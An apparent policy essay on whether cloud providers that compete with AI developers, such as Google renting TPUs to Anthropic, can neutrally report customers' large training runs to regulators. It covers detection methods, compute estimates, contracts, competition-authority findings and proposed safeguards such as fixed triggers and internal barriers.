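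Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single power meter for a whole data centre could detect training. Chips in training switch between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the building's power use a regular rhythm. In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide anything, the method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because the method detects this rhythm, other work with a similar cycle can also trigger it.

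These results make it likely that a provider could recognise a large, ordinary training run, but none of the three experiments used TPUs. The measurements on real hardware came from machines with at most eight chips, and the only data-centre-scale test was a simulation. Accuracy also falls when a customer deliberately disguises its work. But a provider has some advantages that the researchers lacked. It knows how many chips the customer reserved, can see the traffic between them, and can ask the customer what the chips are for and check whether the answer fits what it observes.

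False alarms matter more when few jobs are training runs. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs. At the error rates Rahman and Tajdari found, the software would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 jobs that were not training runs. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They recommended following up uncertain cases before reporting them. Under the 2024 proposed rule, a provider would have to decide when an alarm amounted to "knowledge" of a training run.

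The number format is also an unreliable way to tell training from running a finished model, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Developers once trained mainly with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers and used shorter ones to run finished models, but some now train large models with 8-bit numbers. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, makes the two even harder to distinguish because the model may spend much of its training time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving users.

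### Estimating operations from chip-hours

Once a provider knows that a customer is training a model, it can estimate the number of operations from the chips and hours on the bill. A real training run falls well short of Ironwood's peak of 4,614 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak speed that goes into useful calculation is called utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the estimate for a full pod is:

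- 9,216 chips × 4,614 trillion = about 4.25 × 10^19 operations a second at peak speed
- 40% of that = about 1.7 × 10^19 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (1.7 × 10^19) = about 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days.

The run would take about 15 million chip-hours. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| How the customer uses the pod | Days to reach 10^26 operations | Chip-hours on the bill |
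|---|---|---|
| 8-bit training at 50% utilisation | 54 | 12 million |
| 8-bit training at 40% | 68 | 15 million |
| 8-bit training at 30% | 91 | 20 million |
| 16-bit training at 40% | 136 | 30 million |
| 16-bit training at 30% | 181 | 40 million |
| Half the chips train in 8-bit at 40%, half serve users | 136 | 30 million |

The number format makes such a large difference because Ironwood runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers. Many training runs mix the two formats and would fall in between. The earlier estimate of 24 million chip-hours assumed 16-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

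Two customers with the same bill for 30 million chip-hours could therefore have done very different amounts of training. If a customer used every chip for 8-bit training at 40% utilisation, it performed about 2 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. If it trained with 16-bit numbers and used half the chips to serve its users, training accounts for only about 5 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold.

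A customer's bill sets an upper limit on how much computing the customer could have done on the provider's chips. Even at full speed on 8-bit numbers, 10^26 operations would take about 6 million Ironwood chip-hours, so a provider can rule out any customer that has used fewer, unless that customer is also using chips elsewhere. Billing records alone would rule out nearly all customers. Heim and colleagues call this kind of figure a theoretical compute budget, as distinct from an empirical one, which uses measurements of how much of the chips' capacity was used.

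Power readings give the provider only a rough estimate of how much computation a customer has done. An Ironwood chip draws about a kilowatt, so a drop of several megawatts would show that much of a pod had stopped working. But a chip can draw nearly full power while doing useful calculations at only 40% of its peak speed. To count those calculations reliably, the provider needs detailed readings from the chips or a truthful answer from the customer.

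If a developer splits a training run between clouds, each provider's estimate covers only its own part. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the speed of the customer's cluster as well as the total computation it has performed. A cluster fast enough to reach the threshold within a few months would attract attention even if the customer left before reaching it.

### What is particular to TPUs

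Google designs the TPU, writes its compiler and supplies tools for monitoring it, whereas a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips didn't design them and doesn't write most of the software that controls them. A customer with a slow or failing training run on TPUs will often need help from Google, which is also the company most able to understand what can be learned about the run from the problem.

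Using Google's compiler doesn't in itself show Google the customer's code, since the compiler normally runs on the machines the customer has rented. Google learns more when the customer asks for help or sends it diagnostic files. For example, an experienced engineer could use a record of how long each part of a training step takes to infer something about the model's structure and where the developer has found ways to save time.

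Google Cloud also publishes ready-made training settings for popular open models on Ironwood, along with the time each step should take. It offers a diagnostics service to help customers improve their runs. Customers who reserve chips in its "All Capacity" mode can see the layout, use and health of all their reserved hardware. Google can presumably see at least as much, because it has to maintain that hardware.

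Training Gemini gives Google a less obvious advantage. A provider needs examples of how different kinds of work look on its own machines in order to recognise them, and Google has detailed records of large runs on the same chips. It also knows what utilisation a good team can achieve, so it could probably replace the wide range in the table with a much narrower estimate. This would make Google's reports to a regulator more accurate, but Google could make the same estimate for its own planning.

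A developer can limit what Google learns by writing its own tuning software, removing details from the files it sends to support, and keeping its most sensitive experiments on other chips. A company as large as Anthropic can afford to do this, but a smaller one may have to choose between secrecy and getting its run to work.

### What Google's terms cover

Google's contracts treat the material a customer uploads differently from the records Google creates while running the service. In the August 2023 version of its privacy notice, Google Cloud defines "Customer Data" as the data customers provide for processing. For a developer, this would include its code, training data and model. Google handles this material on the customer's instructions, under a separate data-processing agreement.

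"Service Data" is personal information that Google collects or generates while providing and administering the service, such as account details. The fact that a company used 15 million chip-hours between March and May isn't obviously personal information, and the company didn't upload that figure for processing, so it may fall outside both categories. Yet it is one of the facts a competitor would most like to know.

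Confidentiality clauses may fill some of this gap. Google's terms for US government buyers limit how it may use a customer's confidential information, and customers keep the rights to their data and applications. The wording of each contract determines whether usage figures that Google generates count as the customer's confidential information. A customer spending billions of dollars can negotiate that wording, so Anthropic's protection may be much better than the standard terms suggest.

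The same government terms let Google use customers' feedback and suggestions about its services "without restriction". This is sensible for routine suggestions, such as a clearer menu, but a rival's engineers may reveal part of their research plan if they explain which change to the chip would speed up their next model.

Customers can get tighter control over Service Data for some products. Under an option Google Cloud last updated in December 2025, a customer can have Google act as a "processor", a company that handles personal data only on someone else's instructions. The option covers four products, including Compute Engine, Google's service for renting machines. Customers can rent Ironwood through Compute Engine, but the list of covered products doesn't name TPUs, so a developer would want Google to confirm in writing that the option covers them.

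Providers give themselves fairly broad permission to use the records they keep on customers. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of several providers, including Google Cloud, and found that the providers use these records for billing, marketing, detecting fraud and improving their services. The policies don't list planning a competing AI model as a use, but planning data centres and chips, which also affects Gemini, could count as improving the service.

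### How the same data would help a competitor

A regulator wants to know about a large training run early enough to ask questions before anyone can use the model, so it needs to know who is training, how much computing power they are using and when they expect to finish. A competitor could use the same facts to decide when to release its own model and how much to spend on it.

Suppose a rival reserves three full pods from January and runs them at a steady load until late April. In May its use becomes irregular, and it starts renting small clusters in Europe and Asia, close to its users. A regulator reading the usage records would conclude that a large training run had probably ended. A competitor would also infer that a new model was probably weeks from release, and might bring forward an announcement or cut its prices.

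The number of operations also gives a rough idea of the model's size. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, a run of 10^26 operations could produce a model of about 900 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, or one of about 290 billion parameters trained on 58 trillion. The smaller model would cost much less to serve. A competitor that also saw how many chips the developer used to serve each model might be able to tell which was more likely.

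Such inferences have limits. Developers abandon some training runs and use many of their chips for experiments that never become products. Since Anthropic spreads its work across several clouds, Google could mistake a move to Amazon's chips for the end of a training run. Computing records are also a poor guide to how good a model will be, because that depends heavily on data and methods the provider can't see.

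Some of this information is already public. Anthropic's prospectus gives its minimum payments to Google, and competitors can learn from announcements that the company is expanding. But the payment figures cover years, while a provider's records could show which week a training run began. Competitors also can't tell from a contract's total size how the customer divides its chips between training and serving users.

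### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has looked at how information passes between cloud companies and AI developers. In January 2024 it ordered the companies in three partnerships to supply documents: Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. All three cloud companies also develop their own AI models. The agency's staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

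The staff found that the partnerships gave cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not have. To protect trade secrets, the staff left out many names and often wrote only that "at least one" company had done something, so most of the findings about the three partnerships can't be attributed to Google in particular.

According to the FTC staff, the agreements could give cloud companies access to model specifications and to the methods developers used to build and test their models. At least one cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. A provider could learn far less from power readings and bills.

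Employees also carried knowledge between the companies. At least one partnership let employees work inside the other company's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. Developers also met regularly with their cloud partners to solve technical problems. These meetings helped the developers, so a rule that banned such contact outright would hurt them as well.

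Cloud companies also received commercial information. At least one could see how many customers its partner had and followed its weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. Cloud companies that sold their partners' models through their own platforms could see which models customers preferred, including models from developers outside the partnerships.

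In the finding closest to a training report, one cloud company wrote that its partnership gave it a "crystal ball" for seeing what AI infrastructure would be needed several years ahead. It expected this to help its chips, networks and data centres compete. The partnerships also included plans to develop chips together, so that cloud companies could design hardware around the needs of leading developers. This suggests that at least one cloud company saw strategic value in a developer's computing plans, apart from what it learned about the models.

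These were unusually close relationships, and the developers had agreed to share much of the information in return for investment and computing power. An ordinary customer that rents TPUs under a standard contract would reveal far less. However, the FTC staff noted that cloud companies can learn about customers by monitoring their use of the service, which requires no special partnership. The documents end in September 2024, before Google and Anthropic announced their largest TPU deals.

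The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or establish how much of an advantage the information gave the three cloud companies. They said determining the size of the advantage might require finding out what cloud companies outside the partnerships already knew. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's review, called the study's significance uncertain because the study began under Biden, and the Trump administration may have other priorities.

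## Whether a competitor can be a neutral reporting agent

A reporting agent is a private company legally required to tell the government about its customers. The 2024 proposed rule would give American cloud providers this role, including those that compete with the customers they report. A provider is neutral, as the term is used here, if it treats similar customers the same way, regardless of what it stands to gain or lose.

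Suppose Sundvik AI, the invented Norwegian developer, and a Danish bank each rent 50,000 Ironwood chips from the same provider and use them in the same way. Sundvik sells a chatbot that competes with the provider's own, while the bank is training a model for its staff. A neutral provider would ask both the same questions and report both or neither.

Neutrality differs from accuracy. A provider that reports only Sundvik isn't neutral, even if every figure in its report is right. A provider whose monitoring software wrongly flags 3% of harmless jobs can still be neutral if it flags rivals and other customers at the same rate.

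Independence means having no stake in the result. A provider with its own chatbot isn't independent of Sundvik, but it could still be neutral by applying one written procedure to every customer. A cloud company with no AI models is independent of Sundvik in that respect, but it might treat its best customer leniently. Confidentiality concerns who may see the information. A provider could report Sundvik and the bank even-handedly and still pass Sundvik's training schedule to its own product managers.

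### The argument against neutrality

The case against relying on a competing provider has three premises and a conclusion:

- Deciding what to report requires judgement.
- The provider gains or loses by the decision.
- The government can't cheaply check the decision.
- Therefore the provider's reports will be skewed in its own favour.

A rule can avoid most of the need for judgement by setting a numerical threshold. BIS's November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for the total computing power that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides to companies from the listed countries. Some judgement remains because the rule depends on what a supplier knows at the time of the transaction, as Morrison Foerster explains. The supplier has to predict whom a data centre will serve and work out who ultimately owns those customers.

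A training threshold measured in operations leaves more room for judgement, mostly in cases near the threshold. Billing records are enough to rule out customers far below it, and training runs far above it are just as easy to classify, but the provider can only estimate for those in between.

Whether the provider has a stake in the result is also open to dispute. A training report would not stop a rival's training, and a provider that annoys a customer may lose that customer's business. Google competes with Anthropic but also rents chips to it and owns 13.4% of it, so Google's interests partly offset each other. Any remaining bias may be too small to influence a compliance officer whose pay doesn't depend on Gemini's success.

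That is a good answer to the fear that a provider would plot against its rivals, but it is less convincing against ordinary bias, which could affect how long staff spend on a doubtful case or whose explanation they find plausible. The stakes are also higher under the November 2026 rule, because a provider that says it can't rule out a Chinese parent company has a respectable reason to keep a foreign rival off its chips abroad.

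The strongest contrary evidence is against the premise about checking. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspectors visited, especially when the authorities followed up with action. The increase wasn't confined to low-quality reports. Inspectors would also have fewer cloud providers than banks to visit. A 2023 article in the newsletter Interconnected counted more than 4,000 American banks but only a handful of clouds that mattered for AI.

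An inspector can compare a filed report with the provider's billing records. Finding a report that the provider should have filed but didn't is harder, because the inspector has to search the records of customers nobody has flagged. With a few dozen very large customers, this search is manageable if the government employs people who can understand the records.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. The premises show that a provider has a motive and an opportunity to skew its reports. Whether it does also depends on the penalties, the business it might lose and how much its staff care about following the rules. The argument therefore gives reason to expect some bias, mainly in doubtful cases, but not to expect every report to be unfair.

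### Gatekeepers and whistleblowers

Legal scholars have studied a similar problem with accountants, lawyers and employers. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines when the law should hold third parties liable for misconduct that they might have prevented but didn't commit or mainly profit from. It distinguishes gatekeepers, who prevent misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as an auditor does by refusing to approve false accounts, from whistleblowers, who tell the authorities.

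The 2024 proposed rule would mainly require a cloud provider to report customers, and the provider could go on serving them afterwards. The November 2026 rule requires the provider to withhold the chips until BIS grants a licence. A biased provider could expose a rival to official attention under the proposed rule, but under the 2026 rule it can deny the rival the computing power it needs.

Kraakman thought gatekeeping suits serious misconduct that penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter. The gatekeeper must be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost, and must act regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or where else it could go. Cloud providers do fairly well on detection but worse on the last condition, because a customer that one provider turns away may find another that asks fewer questions.

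Kraakman's theory also fits training reports imperfectly because training a large model is usually lawful, so the provider would be reporting an activity that the government wants to know about, not misconduct. In his theory, the third party is not the main beneficiary of the misconduct it fails to prevent, but a competing provider could profit from a rival's training, by collecting rent, or from the rival's difficulties.

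In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) describes a role closer to Google's, in which regulators increasingly expect large firms to police other businesses by writing inspection rights into contracts and punishing violations. Van Loo considers this a promising tool for regulators short of money, but warns that a badly designed system gives the firms "unaccountable authority". If Google had to ask Oracle about its planned customers before shipping it TPUs, Google would gain some of that authority over a business partner and, indirectly, over Oracle's customers.

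### What happened when banks had to report suspicions

American banks file two main kinds of report. They must file the first for any cash transaction above $10,000, which takes almost no judgement. Criminals avoided it by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, so in 1996 the government introduced the second, the suspicious activity report. Regulators deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that criminals couldn't learn the rule and work around it.

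In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts models how penalties affect a bank's reports of suspected money laundering. The bank monitors a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering. The government sees only whether the bank files a report. It fines the bank if it later proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

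If the fine is too low, the bank doesn't bother to monitor. A moderate fine leads it to monitor and report the transactions that look suspicious. But if the fine is very high, the bank reports everything to be safe, and its reports become useless. With invented numbers, suppose that 50 of 1,000 transactions are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time:

- If the bank reports only those that look suspicious, it files 140 reports, of which 45 (32%) concern real laundering.
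- If it reports everything, it files 1,000 reports, of which 50 (5%) concern real laundering.

In the second case the government learns nothing, because it could have guessed 5% without the bank.

American data from the period fit the model. Fines by the Treasury's financial crime bureau for failing to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. The bureau complained of "defensive filing", meaning reports that banks filed to protect themselves whether or not the activity was suspicious. One false report concerned Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. Prosecutions in which money laundering was the most serious charge peaked in 1999 and then declined.

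This evidence is only suggestive. The attacks of September 2001 changed what investigators worked on, which could have reduced laundering prosecutions even if the reports stayed the same. A report can also help to convict someone of a crime other than laundering. Gara and colleagues give some reason to think that the kind of pressure on banks matters. A fine for missed reports gives a bank a reason to file more, while an inspector can also ask how the bank chose what to file.

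The comparison with banks fails for Google in several ways. A bank's customers are mostly in other industries, so reporting one rarely helps the bank's own products. No ordinary bank depends on one customer as Google Cloud depends on Anthropic. A customer that distrusts its bank can choose among thousands of others, but a developer that needs 50,000 connected chips has very few providers to choose from.

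Banks also file so many reports that a regulator can look for patterns, such as a branch that reports one group of customers unusually often. A cloud provider might report only five or ten training runs a year. If seven of ten reports were about rivals, the cause could be bias, or it could be that AI developers train the largest models. But officials could read ten reports carefully, so overwhelming them with reports is a smaller danger here than it was with banks.

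### Adding a competitor's interest

Takáts's bank doesn't care which customer it reports. Suppose instead that the reporting agent is a cloud provider that competes with its customer, and that it thinks there is a 2% chance the customer's job is reportable. If the job is reportable and the provider says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the government will find out. The contract is worth $100 million, so the maximum civil penalty under the 2024 proposed rule would be $200 million. The expected penalty for saying nothing is 0.02 × 0.10 × $200 million, or $400,000.

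Filing a report costs $20,000 in staff time and carries a 5% risk that the customer leaves. The provider expects $10 million in profit from either Sundvik or the Danish bank, so the expected cost of reporting either one is $520,000. But trouble for Sundvik would be worth $200,000 to the provider's chatbot business. A third, much larger customer brings the provider $100 million in profit.

| Customer | Expected penalty avoided by reporting | Competitive gain from reporting | Expected cost of reporting | Does the provider report? |
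|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish bank | $400,000 | none | $520,000 | No |
| Sundvik, a rival | $400,000 | $200,000 | $520,000 | Yes |
| Very large customer | $400,000 | none | $5.02 million | No |

The evidence about the three customers is identical, but the provider reports only its rival. If all three had plainly passed a fixed threshold, the 2% would become nearly 100% and the expected penalty would rise to about $20 million. The provider would then report all of them, whatever its commercial interests.

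The numbers are invented, and companies seldom pay the maximum penalty. If the government usually settled for 5% of it, the expected penalty above the threshold would be about $1 million, and the provider would still not report its largest customer. The example also assumes, as Takáts does, that the government judges the provider by how things turn out. Under the proposal's "knowledge" test, a provider with honest doubts shouldn't face a penalty, but it may have to prove what it knew at the time.

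### Reporting a rival too readily

A provider could report a rival on thin evidence, or demand more documents from it than from other customers. The rival would then have to answer officials' questions in the middle of a training run. It would have little ground to complain, because a report can be premature without containing anything false.

Penalties do little to prevent this, since they punish missing reports much more than unnecessary ones. High enough penalties may restore neutrality, because a provider that fears them will report the Danish bank as well as Sundvik. The rival would no longer be at a disadvantage, but the reports would be less useful to the government.

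The risk of losing revenue is a better restraint, although it protects large customers more than small ones. A provider would think hard before offending Anthropic. Losing Sundvik would cost it much less, and the other providers available to Sundvik may also be Sundvik's competitors. A developer that has committed money years ahead can't leave quickly either, but it can take its next contract elsewhere and tell other developers why.

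A fixed threshold protects small developers best because it gives the provider no reason to report a customer that is clearly below it. But it wouldn't stop a provider from refusing to rent chips to a rival in the first place, as Google reportedly did when OpenAI wanted its most powerful TPUs.

### Sparing a large tenant or a part-owned company

A provider may also be tempted not to report a customer that brings in a lot of money. It could accept a vague explanation of what the chips are for, or put off a decision until the training run has finished. A customer that can credibly threaten to leave is less likely to be reported, whether or not a report is justified.

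The maximum penalty in the 2024 proposed rule grows with the value of the transaction, so it rises with the provider's incentive not to report. A provider would also struggle to claim that it didn't know about a very large training run if a foreign customer had reserved several full groups of Ironwood chips for months, especially if the rule set a numerical threshold. If another cloud provider reported the same customer, that could also expose the omission.

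Anthropic would be the obvious test if the rule covered American customers, because Google, as its supplier and shareholder, would lose money if a report caused Anthropic serious trouble. In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Google had not acquired "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises.

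Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, and it had no seat on the board. A private side letter, first signed in October 2022, gave Google the right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors. The CMA read many of the companies' internal documents and found no sign that Google was steering Anthropic's commercial policy.

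The finding makes it less likely that Google could tell Anthropic how to behave towards a regulator. It doesn't settle whether Google would avoid reporting Anthropic, since a shareholder can profit from a company it doesn't control. The CMA had no reason to ask whether a customer of Anthropic's size could influence Google. The decision also dates from November 2024, before the two companies' largest TPU deals.

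The CMA found "significant levels of contact" between Google and Anthropic and noted that it was mostly technical. For a merger authority, this counts against the idea that Google was setting Anthropic's strategy. It is less reassuring about Google's neutrality as a reporting agent, because a supplier's engineers also learn about a customer's training runs through technical contact.

### Using the data in-house

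A provider could file fair reports and still use what it learned about a rival to plan its own products. This is mainly a breach of confidentiality, but it can also undermine neutrality. If information about a rival is more useful to the provider than information about a customer such as a bank, the provider has a reason to ask the rival more questions and say that the law requires them.

Anthropic has shown how much a supplier can learn from a rival's use of its service. In February 2026 it accused MiniMax, a Chinese developer, of secretly using Claude's answers to train its own model. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic discovered this before MiniMax released the model and compared the timing with MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Because MiniMax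 sent its questions to Anthropic, Anthropic could see more than a chip provider normally would. But a chip provider could also compare the timing of a rival's activity with the rival's public plans.

Verizon has misused information that rival telephone companies had to give it. When a customer switched phone companies and wanted to keep the same number, the new company had to send a request to the old one. Verizon used the requests it received to identify departing customers and offer them incentives to stay. In 2008 the US telecommunications regulator found that this broke a law protecting information that one carrier receives from another, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2009.

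The evidence about cloud companies is less direct. The Federal Trade Commission's staff described how much cloud companies could learn from their AI partners, largely with the partners' agreement. The CMA was examining control over Anthropic, not the handling of its data. Neither inquiry established that a cloud provider had secretly used a rival tenant's records against it, but neither was designed to investigate this, so they offer little assurance that it doesn't happen.

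The usual restraints on a provider misusing its customer reports are weak. A fixed threshold determines when the provider must file a report but doesn't restrict how its staff use the copy it keeps. Penalties and lost revenue matter only if someone discovers the misuse, and a rival that sees Google cut its prices a week before a launch can't tell whether Google used its customer records or guessed correctly.

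### Leaving out its own training

Google could comply with the 2024 proposed rule and still leave Gemini out of its reports, because Google isn't its own customer. The government would then get a distorted view of the industry even if every report were accurate and even-handed.

The restraints on the other distortions don't work against this one. The provider faces no penalty for omitting what the law doesn't require, it has no customer to lose, and no threshold triggers a report. A threshold would help if the same rule covered in-house training, but the provider would then be reporting on itself. It would be tempted to report late or to estimate its own operations at the low end of the range, and no outside company would hold the billing records that could expose this.

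The omission also gives customers a reasonable complaint, even when nobody has misused anything, if only their plans go to the government and the supplier keeps a copy. A developer might accept that its supplier has to report it if the supplier's own training is reported too.

### When AI developers reported their rivals

American AI developers have already reported competitors for distillation, although no law required them to. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

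On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*). OpenAI said it had detected new methods of evading its defences, and it had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model (Taipei Times, 2026).

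Eleven days later, Anthropic publicly named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and said they had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and other account records, in some cases with help from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said it was sharing technical evidence with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

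Google has made similar accusations. In April testimony to the same House committee, Mahmood (2026) listed it with Anthropic and xAI among the American developers that had accused Chinese companies of distillation. So Google has already informed on rivals, but it did so as a developer protecting its models, not as a cloud provider reporting its customers.

In September the government made the accusation itself, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

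That month, Anthropic itself attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba between May and July, and more than 400,000 linked to Xiaomi, which the agencies did not name. The agencies' list doesn't simply repeat Anthropic's, which is mildly reassuring. It would be stronger confirmation if the agencies had evidence that didn't come from the companies.

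Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless. The ministry argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that Washington was trying to suppress competition. The ministry has an obvious interest too, but by alleging a double standard it is disputing the accusers' neutrality, and even completely accurate evidence wouldn't answer that objection.

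The accusations are probably mostly accurate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another and had separate records, yet they described much the same conduct. Their agreement is weaker evidence of neutrality, since all three gain if the government acts against Chinese developers. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls, a policy it already supported.

One test of neutrality would be whether these companies would report an American rival that did the same thing on the same scale. The cases wouldn't be entirely alike, because the Chinese developers also broke Anthropic's restriction on access to Claude in China and by Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. There are also legitimate reasons to worry more about a foreign developer's military ties. Still, the companies chose whom to accuse and when, and the government heard first about the rivals they most wanted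 to stop.

A mandatory rule would take away some of that choice, which is an argument for the 2024 proposal over a voluntary system like the one in the Cloud Security Act. It would also take away a safeguard the accused developers had, which was that they knew what their accusers had said and could deny it in public. A training report would go to BIS privately, and the customer might never see what it contained.

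### Whether another provider would be more neutral

Amazon has much the same conflicts as Google, since it also designs chips, develops its own models and rents computing to Anthropic. Together the two companies own nearly 30% of Anthropic, and Amazon has the larger share. Amazon might have somewhat less reason to hinder a rival chatbot, because AI models are less central to its business than search and Gemini are to Google's, but it has at least as much reason to treat Anthropic leniently.

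Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. It also rents computing to Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, so it could be tempted to report one customer and spare the other. Its ties to smaller developers have varied. According to *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships* (2024), a review by the law firm Linklaters, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found Microsoft's agreements with the French developer Mistral too minor to make Mistral dependent on it. But the CMA treated Microsoft's dealings with Inflection, another developer, as a merger, largely because Inflection's core team had moved to Microsoft. It cleared the merger because Inflection had little business in the UK.

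A cloud company without its own models, such as CoreWeave, would be a more neutral reporting agent than Google, Amazon or Microsoft in three respects. It has no chatbot to protect, so it gains little from reporting a developer too readily. It has no product team that could use the developer's training schedule, and no frontier training of its own to leave out of its reports.

A smaller cloud would probably be worse at reporting its largest customers. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and a company that depends so heavily on one customer has a strong reason not to upset it. A smaller cloud may also report less accurately, because it hasn't trained leading models on its own chips and has less experience of what such a training run looks like.

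These companies also depend on their chip suppliers. Interconnected warned in 2023 that heavier regulation would favour the largest clouds, and that new ones would need the backing of a company like Nvidia to compete. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). To meet that requirement, a cloud company might turn away a Chinese customer that the law allows it to serve, or understate how much of its revenue comes from China.

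Renting TPUs from a smaller cloud company might not remove Google's influence either. Fluidstack, the London company that agreed to host TPUs in New York, has no leading model, but in 2025 Google guaranteed part of Fluidstack's lease payments at data centres belonging to two bitcoin-mining companies. A developer that chose Fluidstack to keep its plans from Google would want to know what Fluidstack had agreed to tell Google in return for the guarantees.

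## Safeguards for reporting by a competitor

Replacing Google with another cloud company would mostly exchange one conflict of interest for another, so it may be more useful to change what the rule requires of whichever company reports. A competing provider may report a rival too readily, spare a valuable tenant, use what it learns for its own products, or leave its own training out of its reports. The six safeguards below address different parts of this problem. The Commerce Department could probably add some of them to the 2024 proposed rule, but others would need an act of Congress.

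### A fixed trigger with automatic filing

Under the 2024 proposed rule, a provider would have to judge whether a transaction "could result" in a reportable model. A fixed trigger would replace that judgement with a number that the provider's billing system can calculate. For each foreign customer, the system would multiply the peak speed of the rented chips by the time the customer had them. If the trigger were 10^26 potential operations within any 90 days, a customer would reach it by renting about 2,800 Ironwood chips for the full 90 days, or about 6 million chip-hours. The system would send BIS a notice once a customer passed the trigger. An employee could stop the notice only by overriding the system, which would leave a record.

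This guards against both over-reporting rivals and being lenient with large customers. The provider couldn't report Sundvik AI, the invented Norwegian developer, over a suspicion that had only a 2% chance of being right, or accept a vague explanation from a customer that spends billions.

The trigger's main drawback is that it is based on what a customer could have trained, whether or not the customer trained anything. A foreign bank that runs a finished chatbot on 3,000 Ironwood chips would set it off. Raising the trigger to 15 million chip-hours, roughly what a training run of 10^26 operations needs at 40% utilisation, would spare the bank but miss a developer that uses its chips efficiently enough to finish such a run in 12 million. The lower trigger seems better if the notice contains little besides the chip-hours, because an unnecessary notice then does the bank little harm.

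Publishing the threshold also lets companies see what will go unreported. Until 2001, companies had to notify the US government of most mergers above about $10 million. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million, and the economist Thomas Wollmann found in *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) that mergers between competitors became more common among the newly exempt deals. A developer could similarly spread its work over several accounts or clouds to stay below the threshold. The billing system can add up accounts with the same ultimate parent company, but someone must first identify that parent.

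Some room for judgement would therefore remain, as it does under the November 2026 rule even though that rule sets an exact limit. A trigger for training reports also wouldn't change the identity checks, so a provider could still ask a rival for more documents than it asks of other customers.

### A barrier between compliance staff and model developers

A fixed trigger controls only when a provider files a report. To control what its staff do with the information, the provider would also need to separate its compliance team from its model team. The employees who check customers and file reports would not work on AI models, and they would store their records where model developers couldn't open them. The provider would log every time someone opened a record. Anyone moving from the compliance team to the model team might have to wait a year.

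A legal ban would back this up by prohibiting the provider from using the records for anything except running the service, keeping it secure and complying with the law. The need-to-know restriction in the 2024 proposed rule is a much weaker version of such a ban.

A strict barrier would be difficult for Google because the engineers who best understand why a training run is slow on TPUs may also tune TPUs for Gemini. If the barrier covered these engineers, Google would have to build two expert teams or give its customers worse support. If it left them out, the people who learn most about a rival's work could use that knowledge on Gemini. Planning new data centres raises a similar difficulty because Google has to forecast how many chips its customers will need, and the same forecast helps it decide how many to allocate to Gemini.

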